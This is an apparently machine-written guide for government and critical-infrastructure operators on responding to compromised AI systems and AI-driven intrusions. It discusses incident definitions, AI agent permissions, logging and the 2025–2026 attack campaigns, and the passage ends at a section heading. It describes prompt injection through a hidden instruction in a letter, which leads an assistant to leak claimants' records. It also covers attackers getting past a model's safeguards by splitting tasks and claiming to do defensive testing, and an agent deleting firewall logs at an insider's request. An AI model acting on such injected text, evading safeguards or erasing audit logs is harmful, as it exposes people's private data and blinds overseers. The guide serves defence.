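# Responding to compromised AI systems and to cyberattacks that use AI: a guide for government and critical-infrastructure operators

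## The two kinds of incident and what a playbook does

Incident response means finding a breach of computer security, stopping it, repairing the damage and learning from it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has added two kinds of incident. An attacker may turn an organisation's own AI system against it, or use AI to break into the organisation's network. Government agencies and the operators of essential services such as water, power and hospitals have to be ready for both. Many organisations prepare by writing playbooks, which set out who does what, and in which order, during a given kind of incident.

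Two federal agencies shape incident response in the United States: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the general guidance, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defence of civilian federal networks.

### A compromised assistant, an intruder with agents, and a mixture

Suppose a benefits agency gives its caseworkers an AI assistant that reads incoming letters, looks up records and drafts replies. One letter contains a sentence, in type too small for a person to notice, instructing the assistant to copy other claimants' records into its answer. The assistant does so. Security specialists call this prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it and the model follows the attacker's instructions. The letter arrived by the normal route, and the assistant used only the access the agency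 had given it. The agency now has a compromised AI system, meaning one whose model, data, instructions, tools or credentials an attacker has altered, taken over or stolen.

Attackers can also achieve the same result more slowly, for example through data poisoning, which means changing a model's behaviour by tampering with the data it trains on or looks up. Data poisoning can leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present.

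An AI-driven intrusion can hit an organisation that owns no AI, such as a water utility. An attacker might target the utility with AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through software tools. The agents find an unpatched remote-access server, get in, collect passwords and move from machine to machine towards the operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reported numerous incidents of this type by November 2026, at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. The attacks used familiar techniques at greater speed and scale.

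Both kinds of incident can also happen at once. An intruder already inside a network may take over an AI agent that the operator installed, such as an IT support agent with permission to reset passwords. Responders who treat this only as a network intrusion will look for malicious software and stolen staff accounts, and the agent's activity will look authorised because the agent has permission to do it. If they treat it only as an AI problem, they will repair the agent and leave the intruder in the network. Each playbook therefore needs a step that checks for the other kind of incident. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) already has responders ask which accounts an attacker holds and at what level of privilege, and this check should include the accounts of AI agents.

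NIST has drawn a slightly different line. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop, proposes one category for attacks on AI ("AI as the object") and another for harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI ("AI as the subject"). It classes a state's use of several accounts with an AI provider to run hacking operations as misuse. That makes sense for the provider, whose product someone has abused. It helps the water utility much less, because it puts the break-in its staff face in the same category as chatbots that flatter their users. For an operator, the more useful test is whether the AI involved is its own or the attacker's.

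### The ordinary cycle

The standard American text on incident response is the third revision of NIST's Special Publication 800-61, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It defines an event as anything observable that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is an event with a negative consequence, whatever its cause. A 2014 federal law defines a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that, without legal authority, endangers or is about to endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or the data on it. An actual or imminent breach of the law or of a security policy also counts. Deciding whether an adverse event is an incident often takes further analysis.

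For the procedure itself, Nelson and colleagues refer readers to CISA's playbook, which CISA wrote for federal civilian agencies under a presidential order of 2021. Its steps are these:

1. Prepare. The agency names an incident manager, installs logging, records what normal activity looks like and sets up ways to communicate that an attacker inside the network cannot read.
2. Detect and analyse. Staff work out whether an incident has happened at all (the suspicious session may be an administrator installing updates), how far it reaches and how the attacker got in. They preserve evidence and build a timeline.
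3. Contain. They isolate affected machines, block the attacker's connections and change passwords and keys.
4. Remove the cause. They rebuild systems from trusted "gold" copies, install patches and close every way back in. If the attacker reappears, they return to analysis.
5. Recover. They reconnect the rebuilt systems, test them and watch for abnormal behaviour.
6. Learn. A review, which CISA calls a hotwash, looks for the root cause, missing policies and unclear lines of authority.

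The 2012 edition of NIST's guide grouped these steps into four phases arranged in a circle. Nelson and colleagues replaced the circle with six functions from NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, keeping the six steps under the new names. Govern, Identify and Protect cover the work that goes on whether or not there is an incident, and Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. They made the change because incidents in 2012 were relatively rare and narrow, and responders usually finished within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. Waiting until the end to pass on lessons now takes too long, so under the new model teams feed improvements back at every stage.

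Revision 3 also no longer explains how to carry out each activity because, Nelson and colleagues argue, the details change too often and vary too much for any static publication. That leaves CISA's playbook as the source of operational detail. The copy that CISA issued in August 2024 is still dated November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, and is still based on the 2012 edition of NIST's guide. Revision 3 itself remains current. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announced a report on the May workshop and listed an update of SP 800-61 as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the label that US federal agencies have used for AI in late 2026.) An operator writing an AI playbook in December 2026 therefore has a current framework in revision 3, but CISA's procedures do not cover AI.

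Writing a playbook still lets the operator make decisions before an incident. Nelson and colleagues recommend that the response policy state which roles have authority to confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment, and note that an organisation's leaders may reserve for themselves the decision to shut down a critical service. If the only person who can approve switching off the benefits assistant is asleep, the assistant keeps sending out records until morning. The operator can decide who can approve a shutdown at night months ahead, in a meeting with the lawyers present, and record the decision in the playbook.

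### Where an AI system breaks the assumptions

An AI-driven intrusion gives responders less time to work through the cycle but doesn't change its logic. The attacker still exploits a weakness, steals credentials and leaves traces on machines that staff can isolate and rebuild. The cycle is harder to apply to a compromised AI system. Microsoft describes the traditional method on its security blog as a replay in which responders trace a known path through the code, find the defect and patch it. Because the same input always gives the same bad output, they can prove that the patch worked.

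With a language model, the same prompt may give harmful output today and something different tomorrow. In the benefits example, the letter might make the assistant leak records on 2 per cent of readings, each independent of the last. A responder who feeds the letter back in 20 times would then have about a two-in-three chance (0.98 to the power 20, or 0.67) of seeing nothing wrong, and may well close the case. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one leak, the responder would need 149 runs. Testing the repair would take the same number, because a handful of clean runs proves very little. If the fault is a backdoor, repeated runs will expose it only if one of them contains the trigger.

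Detection is also difficult because the harmful instruction can be an ordinary sentence. CISA lists the usual clues to an intrusion: internet addresses and domains that attackers are known to use, rules that match known malicious files, and patterns of behaviour. The first two do little against a sentence in a letter, which an attacker can easily reword or translate, but patterns of behaviour still work. In 2021, CISA was already advising agencies to rely on behaviour where they could, because attackers change their infrastructure often and the other clues become outdated. For the assistant, this means monitoring which records it opens and where it sends them, regardless of what the letter said.

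The patch in CISA's fourth step requires a defect that can be removed. Microsoft's responders find that bad behaviour can emerge from the interaction of training data, later adjustments to the model, the user's context and the documents the model has looked up, and that an investigation may narrow down these factors without isolating one defect. They advise building the process to tolerate this ambiguity, since a team that waits for certainty will stall. Many AI compromises will still include an ordinary fault with an ordinary fix, such as a stolen key or an overly broad permission. The benefits agency cannot patch its model's tendency to follow instructions in letters, but it can stop the assistant from opening any file except the one for the claimant who wrote.

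Microsoft's own answer is to repair in stages. Within the first hour, responders block known bad inputs, apply filters or restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related cases and widen the blocks. Changes to the model or its filters come later. Responders monitor the system after every stage, because one successful test does not prove that the problem is fixed. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for securing AI systems by continuous monitoring and updating. A playbook therefore has to treat "recovered" as a judgement about how long the system has behaved well and under how much testing, and give someone the authority to make that judgement.

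Microsoft keeps much of the usual advice, including one person in command, early escalation without blame, and honest statements of what the team knows and what it only suspects. It differs from CISA on when to contain an incident. Microsoft puts containment first and runs the investigation alongside it. CISA warns that some attackers watch the defenders and change their methods when they notice a response, so it asks agencies to weigh the danger of leaving an intruder in place against the danger of alerting the intruder with a partial clean-up. For the benefits assistant, Microsoft's order looks clearly right, because a faulty system can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. The choice is harder for the hijacked IT support agent, because switching it off stops the password resets but also alerts the intruder.

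### What counts as an AI incident

A playbook starts when someone declares an incident, so how much work responders have depends on how "incident" is defined. For a 2024 exercise, CISA limited the term to threats to confidentiality, integrity or availability that need intervention. This means that someone may see or change what they should not, or stop the system from working, and staff have to act. Raunak and Cihon take a related definition from a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with companies and foreign governments. It applies the same three properties to the AI system, to other systems that it enables or creates, and to the information stored on any of them.

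The state of Virginia went much wider. Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, from the state's Office of Data Governance and Analytics, treats as an incident anything that leaves an AI system insecure, inaccurate, in breach of the rules or not working as it should, along with any use of AI on personal information without permission. No attacker need be involved. The template comes with four worked scenarios:

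| Virginia's scenario | An incident under CISA's 2024 definition? |
|---|---|
| An employee pastes a citizen's complaint into a public chatbot | Doubtful: private data leaves the agency, but by accident and with no attack on an AI system |
| A fraud-detection model wrongly flags 50 legitimate benefit applications | No, unless someone tampered with the model |
| An AI vendor reports a breach that exposed personal information | Yes |
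| An agency trains a model on benefits data without the legally required notice | No: this is a breach of privacy law |

Only the vendor's breach clearly counts under both. CISA also requires that an incident need intervention, which would usually exclude an injected instruction that the model ignored. CISA's federal playbook is narrower still, covering only confirmed malicious activity that could amount to a major incident. It explicitly excludes spills of classified information that staff believe were unintentional.

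The breadth of Virginia's template adds to staff workload. The template sets a deadline of one hour for a severity rating, four hours for a meeting of the system's owner, the data governance officer, IT security and legal counsel, five business days for a full investigation, ten for corrections and twenty for a review. The lowest severity level includes minor errors in AI output that staff have already found and corrected, and the template does not exempt that level from the deadlines. If an office's assistant drafts 500 letters a day and one in a hundred needs a correction, the template, read literally, gives that office five new incidents every working day and about a hundred open at any time. No office will handle that many, so staff will stop reporting incidents, including the serious ones. An agency could avoid this by using one of the template's own triggers, which is output quality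 falling below an accuracy threshold that the agency has set. It could treat errors as routine while accuracy stays above that threshold.

A narrow definition keeps the caseload small, but staff must then know the cause of a problem before they have investigated it. A fraud model that has drifted out of calibration and one that someone has poisoned can look the same at first, with 50 honest applicants given high-risk scores. Under CISA's wording, the case may go to the software team as a quality complaint, and the evidence of tampering may be gone before anyone looks for it. Virginia's template would cover the case from day one, but its investigators then choose between a hallucination (a confident invention by the model), bias in the training data and a failure of human review. That list omits deliberate tampering, although the template does involve the state's security centre in anything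 security-related.

The distinction Nelson and colleagues draw between adverse events and incidents suggests a workable compromise. Staff log wrong or strange output from an AI system as an adverse event, which takes a minute, and keep the related prompts and records. The case becomes an incident when harm is serious or when something points to an attacker, such as a cluster of errors that all favour one party. Agencies will probably have to set such rules themselves for now, since even the vocabulary is still in draft. NIST (2026) released a new taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents, on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December.

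## How attackers use AI agents, and what the attacks of 2025 and 2026 show

The AI-driven intrusions that CISA and its British counterpart described in autumn 2026 relied on software meant for penetration testing, in which organisations pay specialists to break into their networks and report the weak points. This kind of software, called an agentic offensive framework (AOF), directs AI agents through the stages of a test. It works equally well on a network whose owner never agreed to be tested.

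### How a framework runs an intrusion

The best-known framework is ARTEX. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), from the threat research group of the network company Cisco, describes the design, which in outline works like this:

1. A person gives the framework a target and an objective.
2. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks.
3. Worker agents carry out the tasks with security tools, many of them free programs that human testers also use.
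4. The framework records the machines, weaknesses and progress in one shared map.
5. The planner reads the results and chooses the next tasks.

The planner might start its attack on the water utility in the earlier example with the remote-access servers. If the first server is fully patched, the workers record the failure and the planner sends them to the next. Unlike a human intruder, who gets bored or runs out of time, the framework tries every server on the list, and it can attack many other utilities the same way at the same time.

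The ARTEX framework is a separate product from the AI model and can run on different models. If a company that sells access to a model closes an abuser's account, the abuser can connect the same framework to another model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found attackers using cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or buying access from illegal resellers.

People still picked the targets and supervised the agents in the campaigns known so far, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). The FBI believes ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once, Greig (2026) reported in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. That may well be true, but the campaigns with the most publicly available detail were run by state-linked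 groups that already had plenty of expertise.

### The campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first detailed account of a large campaign of this type, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic had noticed the activity in September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

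Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. To get past Claude's safeguards, the operators split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was working for a security firm on a defensive test. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as stolen secrets, which slowed the operators down because they had to check its results.

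The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is Anthropic's estimate of how much of the labour its product did for the attackers. People still made the most important decisions, such as whom to attack. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise (traces, such as internet addresses, that suggest an intrusion), so other organisations could not check their own networks for the same group. Still, the report established that an agent could carry out most of an intrusion against a real organisation. It also said that the attackers ran everything through accounts with one company, Anthropic, which could watch them and shut them down. Later attackers could avoid that weakness.

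### ARTEX and the autumn of 2026

The Hacker News reported in September 2025 that attackers were misusing a framework called HexStrike AI, but ARTEX spread much further. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, and the FBI has traced malicious use back to at least August. Google's threat analysts wrote in September that the more advanced attackers were starting to move from asking chatbots for help to running agents. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide for defenders published at the end of October, also discusses this change.

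On 8 October, after reports of abuse, the developer removed ARTEX from GitHub and said it would become closed source. But someone posted an English translation the same day, and by 24 November GitHub users had made more than 6,900 copies of it, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026).

Security companies disclosed two large campaigns in October. Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX in an attack through ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT providers. The group's agents tried to sign in to the cloud environments of more than 2,250 organisations, and the group took over identities belonging to ConnectWise applications to reach the company's customers. CrowdStrike tied ARTEX to a campaign by Vapor Panda, a group based in China. The group targeted more than 200 organisations,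 including foreign ministries on several continents, and planted malicious software at nine, a lower rate than the handful out of 30 in Anthropic's case.

The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed it four days later (Xinhua, *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October*, 2026). Several applications went offline. The disruption to personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, reportedly lasted more than ten days (Martin, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, 2026). The Commission did not disclose the attack publicly until 19 November. This was the first time the European Union had reported an attack that used an AI tool (Deccan Chronicle, *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms*, 2026).

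Amazon found attackers using a second framework, Cairn, to break into several universities in Asia. Google found Cairn in intrusions at US aerospace companies. National agencies soon issued warnings: the FBI on 13 November, the NCSC on 24 November, CISA on 30 November, and the FBI again on 5 December. The first FBI alert was only about ARTEX. By December, the FBI was warning about the whole class of tools and had added law enforcement to the list of sectors under attack.

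### What the numbers measure

The most important figure for a responder is how long attackers take to gain privileged (administrator-level) access. In several of the Storm-0940 attacks, the group gained this access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. The FBI and Canada's cyber agency have both given the same figure, but they may be describing some of the same intrusions, so it would be risky to count these as three separate findings. The figure also describes the fast cases, so a typical intrusion may take longer. The ConnectWise attacks were probably fast partly because the attackers used stolen identities that customers already trusted.

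Even so, operators should plan for fast attacks, because that is when a slow procedure fails. Virginia's template for AI incidents, for example, allows four hours before key staff meet. If an attacker took three hours to gain administrator privileges, a team that used the full four hours would meet an hour after the attacker had them.

The security company Intezer found 8,427 ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which people control the framework, on the open internet between 1 June and 24 November. Ninety per cent first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the code. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the withdrawal.

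Intezer counted internet addresses, not attackers, so a console that moved to a new server was counted twice. Many consoles belong to researchers and professional testers, and half stayed reachable for no more than about eight days. One console might attack hundreds of organisations or none, and the count would miss any that a careful attacker kept off the open internet. About 4,200 were online in the last week of the data, which is a better guide to the number in use at any one time. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, gave a much lower figure of 1,465 hosts, from a scan by the internet-mapping company Censys in early November. The gap partly reflects fast growth during that month, and probably also differences in method.

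The timing also does not prove that the withdrawal backfired. Word of the tool was spreading in October anyway, and the withdrawal itself made news. The count does show that copies of ARTEX remained after the original was removed.

Companies that help victims recover told Reuters that they had seen 30 to 100 per cent more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that Sygnia, an Israeli response firm, reached full capacity on 29 October, when an Asian client, a US company hit by ransomware, a cryptocurrency company and several European businesses all called at once. People in the industry call the month "Black October". But Kobie (2026) points out in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that not every firm agrees that the industry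 is struggling to keep up.

These figures count customers, and they include all breaches, whether or not AI was involved. They could overstate the rise, because a victim turned away by one firm will call another, and both may log the call. Critical flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites, also emerged in October and gave attackers of every kind a new way in. The shortage of help is more certain than the percentage. An operator whose playbook begins with a call to an outside response firm should check whether the contract requires the firm to help.

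Japan has the steepest official increase. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is roughly eight times the spring rate. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but reports to a privacy regulator are evidence that breaches occurred and contain little information about the attackers' tools. One break-in at a shared supplier could also lead many of its customers to file reports.

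British officials changed their account of the trend within weeks. In late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November, experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true, since attacks could rise sharply and still lag behind the number of newly found flaws (the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in one month). Still, the change suggests that official statements trail events by some weeks.

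### Which government breaches involved AI

Greig lists US government bodies that disclosed breaches in the weeks around CISA's alert. The public evidence falls far short of showing that AI was to blame for all of these breaches.

| Government body | Public link to AI |
|---|---|
| European Commission | Confirmed: a spokesperson said the attackers used a publicly available AI tool. Politico reported that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cyber security service, had identified it as ARTEX; the Commission declined to name it |
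| Unnamed US federal civilian agencies and state and local governments | Confirmed by CISA, without names or numbers |
| Foreign ministries on several continents | CrowdStrike says Vapor Panda targeted them in its ARTEX campaign; being a target does not mean suffering a break-in |
| US departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture; the FBI, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the federal courts | None stated: Greig reports their breaches as happening in the same period |

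CISA's alert does not settle the last row of the table. The agency reported "numerous" incidents, and a spokesperson refused to say how many federal agencies they affected. The alert also does not separate attempts from successful break-ins, as The Hacker News observed. Its federal category covers only civilian executive-branch agencies, so it excludes the Defense Department and the courts. CISA's unnamed cases may include one or more of the civilian departments in the table, but no public information shows which.

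More links may emerge, because victims have trouble establishing that an intruder used a framework. The framework runs on the attacker's own server, so investigators will not find a copy of ARTEX on the victim's machines. They have to infer its use from the pace and pattern of the activity, or from what other investigators know about the attacker's servers. Because AI use is hard to prove and does not change the decision to isolate a machine, a playbook should not make any urgent step depend on proving it.

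### Old weaknesses or a new capability?

Agencies and companies appear to disagree about how much has changed. CISA sees attackers using familiar techniques against the same vulnerabilities, but reaching more organisations and trying a wider variety of routes. The NCSC agreed in its post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The NCSC also found the frameworks noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warned that later ones might be stealthier.

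In the same post, the NCSC said that the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker could not already get, but also that frameworks give "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true if the uplift comes from how the agents work. They are quick, search exhaustively, learn at once from failure and cost little to run. An agent can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. Events over the summer suggest the same. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

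Some evidence on the other side comes from Amazon. It reported in late November that, while breaching the Asian universities, Chinese hackers had apparently used Cairn to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and has not patched. To show that an agent found the flaw, investigators must rule out that the hackers already knew about it and gave it to the agent.

The claim is plausible, though. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 per cent and 17 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "elite".

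The NCSC supplied the strongest evidence of change. On 1 December, one week after saying that the weaknesses were old, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) in response to a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds imitation company networks and has AI models attack them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest network so far. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate way in. It also had stronger security controls and took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

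GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of model use, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its test networks. Vapor Panda's list had about 200 organisations, and that many break-ins at the typical price would cost about $34,000.

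That sum holds only if real networks resemble Zero Energy, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. No security team was watching or responding. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit such use by the public. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. Twelve successes make luck an unlikely explanation, but they all came on one network, so they are weak evidence of how the model would do against a different design.

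The NCSC's two posts mostly don't contradict each other, because they describe different things. The November post reports what attackers had done to British organisations since September, often with cheap open models. The December post draws on what the strongest commercial models could do in a laboratory with their safeguards off. Attackers who can get in through an unpatched server or a forgotten key have no reason to pay for original research, so a real jump in capability could have little visible effect on that month's incidents.

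The NCSC's estimate for December is between the two. The agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards, and it expected such attacks to be detectable.

Amazon's finding is harder to reconcile with a flat statement that nothing is new. If an agent did find the flaw during the intrusion, at least one AOF attack used a new weakness, and the NCSC's statement holds only for the incidents it had seen. CISA's version is easier to defend, because skilled teams have searched for unknown flaws for decades. But the use of new flaws still matters to operators, because patching doesn't protect against a flaw that is still unknown. If agents make zero-days easier to find, operators will have to rely more on spotting and containing intruders who are already inside.

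How soon that happens depends largely on open models, which no company can switch off. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched a leading commercial model from February on a set of 70 narrow cyber tasks, a lag of about four months. The NCSC assumes a lag of four to six months and expects open models to reach the level of the Zero Energy results during 2027. The same lag, counted from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November, would put that between March and May. Those months are a rough guess, because AISI had earlier cautioned that the lag it measured did not predict whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps. They are still soon enough that the NCSC now regards cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and an operator who writes a playbook this winter should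 expect to revise it before the summer.

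## Preparing AI systems so that a compromise can be found and undone

No operator can be sure of keeping attackers out of its AI systems, so Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) bases incident response on being able to see what a system is doing and to contain it when something goes wrong. An operator has to set up both abilities in advance, because it cannot go back and record last month's prompts or take a clean copy of a system that an attacker has already changed.

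### The inventory

When a supplier announces a breach, an agency first has to find out which of its systems depend on that supplier and what those systems can reach. With a current inventory, this takes minutes. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) recommends listing models, interfaces, keys, agents and data, along with their connections and permissions. It recommends this for AI tools that defend networks, but the list suits any AI system. The document is a draft that applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It is now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, and NIST was still reviewing comments on it in November 2026.

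The hardest AI systems to list are those inside products that were not bought as AI. Suppliers increasingly build AI into existing products, and Megas and colleagues warn that buyers may struggle to spot it. An agency will have to ask each of its software suppliers whether they have added AI, and ask again after major updates. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency warns in its *Agentic AI addendum* that agents can keep their access if nobody decommissions them properly. A retired system should therefore stay on the list until someone has cancelled its keys and accounts.

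Here is an entry for the benefits agency's assistant, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Reads incoming letters, looks up claimants' records and drafts replies, about 500 a day |
| Owner | Head of correspondence; the duty manager at night and at weekends |
| Supplier | The company that hosts the model; contract number and 24-hour security contact |
| Model and version | Exact release, in use since 3 August |
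| Instructions and settings | Instructions version 14 and filter rules version 6, both from 2 November |
| Data sources | Scanned letters (anyone can write one); claimants' records; the agency's policy manual |
| Memory | None: each letter starts a fresh session |
| Tools | Open a record; search the manual; save a draft; send routine replies without review |
| Credentials | Its own account, which can open all 80,000 claimants' records |
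| Logs | Separate server; full text for 90 days, other details for two years |
| Known-good version | Copy of 2 November; last test restore on 16 November |
| Service without the AI | Caseworkers reply by hand, about 300 letters a day |

The entry shows why the letter with the hidden instruction worked. The assistant reads text from strangers, can open every claimant's record and can send replies that no caseworker sees. The agency can't stop strangers from writing to it, but it can limit which records the assistant can open or stop the assistant from sending replies that no caseworker has seen.

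### How much access to give an agent

The assistant counts as an agent because it acts through software tools. The main official advice on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), one of the five, announced it on 1 May. The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an imagined case:

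- Privilege: a purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then approve payments.
- Design and configuration: a customer-support agent relies on permission checks from when it started up. An attacker who controls a scheduling add-on uses those old approvals to reach customer accounts.
- Behaviour: an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs while it is there. The agent deletes the logs, because its permissions allow it.
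- Structure: connected agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. They then accept each other's errors as fact, and one of them picks up a malicious tool.
- Accountability: several agents share a decision about a payment, and afterwards nobody can work out which one caused the mistake.

The categories overlap (the update agent also had too much privilege), so they work better as a checklist than as a way to classify incidents. In the first three cases, narrower permissions would have prevented most of the harm.

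The agencies' main advice is therefore never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to extend their autonomy in stages. They also want operators to keep a register of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and have their systems refuse any agent or key that is not on it. This would block an agent that an intruder had started, but not an approved agent that the intruder had taken over.

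The advice seems to leave some room for a narrow design of the benefits assistant. Read literally, it rules the assistant out, since claimants' records are plainly sensitive, but the warning against *broad* access to sensitive data would be pointless if the agencies meant to forbid all access. A cautious agency could begin by letting the assistant sort letters and search the policy manual. It could add record look-up later, with a key that opens one claimant's file and expires when the draft is finished. Ordinary software, not the model, would match the letter to the claimant and issue the key. A hidden instruction to copy other people's records would then fail even if the model acted on it.

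### What to record

Each type of record helps investigators with a different question, and each carries its own risk:

| Record | What it helps to establish | Risk of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, including the letter | Whether someone planted an instruction | Private letters sit in a second place |
| Outputs | What left the agency, and who received it | The log repeats any leaked data |
| Retrieved documents | What the model had read when it went wrong | Copies of claimants' files build up |
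| Tool calls | What the assistant did | Calls can contain passwords and keys |
| Changes to the model, instructions or settings | Whether a change by staff, the supplier or an attacker came first | An intruder learns how the filters work |

The last row is easy to neglect. An investigator learns little from replaying a suspicious letter 149 times unless the model, instructions and settings are the same as when the system first processed it. Megas and colleagues ask organisations to log the thresholds and other settings used when a model produces its output, and to track versions of prompts and filter rules as carefully as they track versions of software.

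The records also have to link each action to the input that led to it. In the purchasing example, the attacker acts under the trusted agent's name, so the audit log looks normal and staff notice late. An entry such as "The assistant opened record 4417" is little use unless the log also identifies the letter that led to it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise denying agents write access to the logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

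The storage needed for logs depends on what the operator saves at each step. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to finish a task, each step adds 2 kilobytes of text, and the model rereads everything so far at every step. Saving the full text each time takes about 40 megabytes per task. Saving only the new text takes 0.4 megabytes, and investigators can rebuild the rest if the operator also records any text that the software dropped from the model's input.

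Privacy is the harder problem, because a log of everything the assistant read would come close to being a second copy of the benefits database. In 250 working days the assistant handles 125,000 letters, more than one for each of the 80,000 claimants. Deleting the full text after 90 days limits the log to about 32,000 letters at any time, but poisoned data or a backdoor may go unnoticed for much longer. The agency can reduce this conflict by keeping less sensitive details, such as record numbers, tool calls and version numbers, for two years. It can also log a pointer to the letter in the case file instead of another copy. Pointers to claimants' records, which change, work only if the database keeps old versions.

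Passwords and keys should never appear in the log, because anyone who steals the log gets them too. Software can replace each key with a reference number, so that investigators can still tell which one the agent used. These filters will miss some passwords and keys, so operators would be wise to consider the logs as sensitive as the data the model can reach. Megas and colleagues apply the same standard to the model itself.

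There is still little official advice on logging for organisations that only use AI. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency, includes collecting evidence and securing the monitoring tools among its ten voluntary practices. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Its definition of a "control incident" also excludes anything an attacker directed, such as the benefits letter. In November, NIST named monitoring and evidence collection as future work, so for now operators will have to decide for themselves what to keep and for how long.

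### Known-good versions

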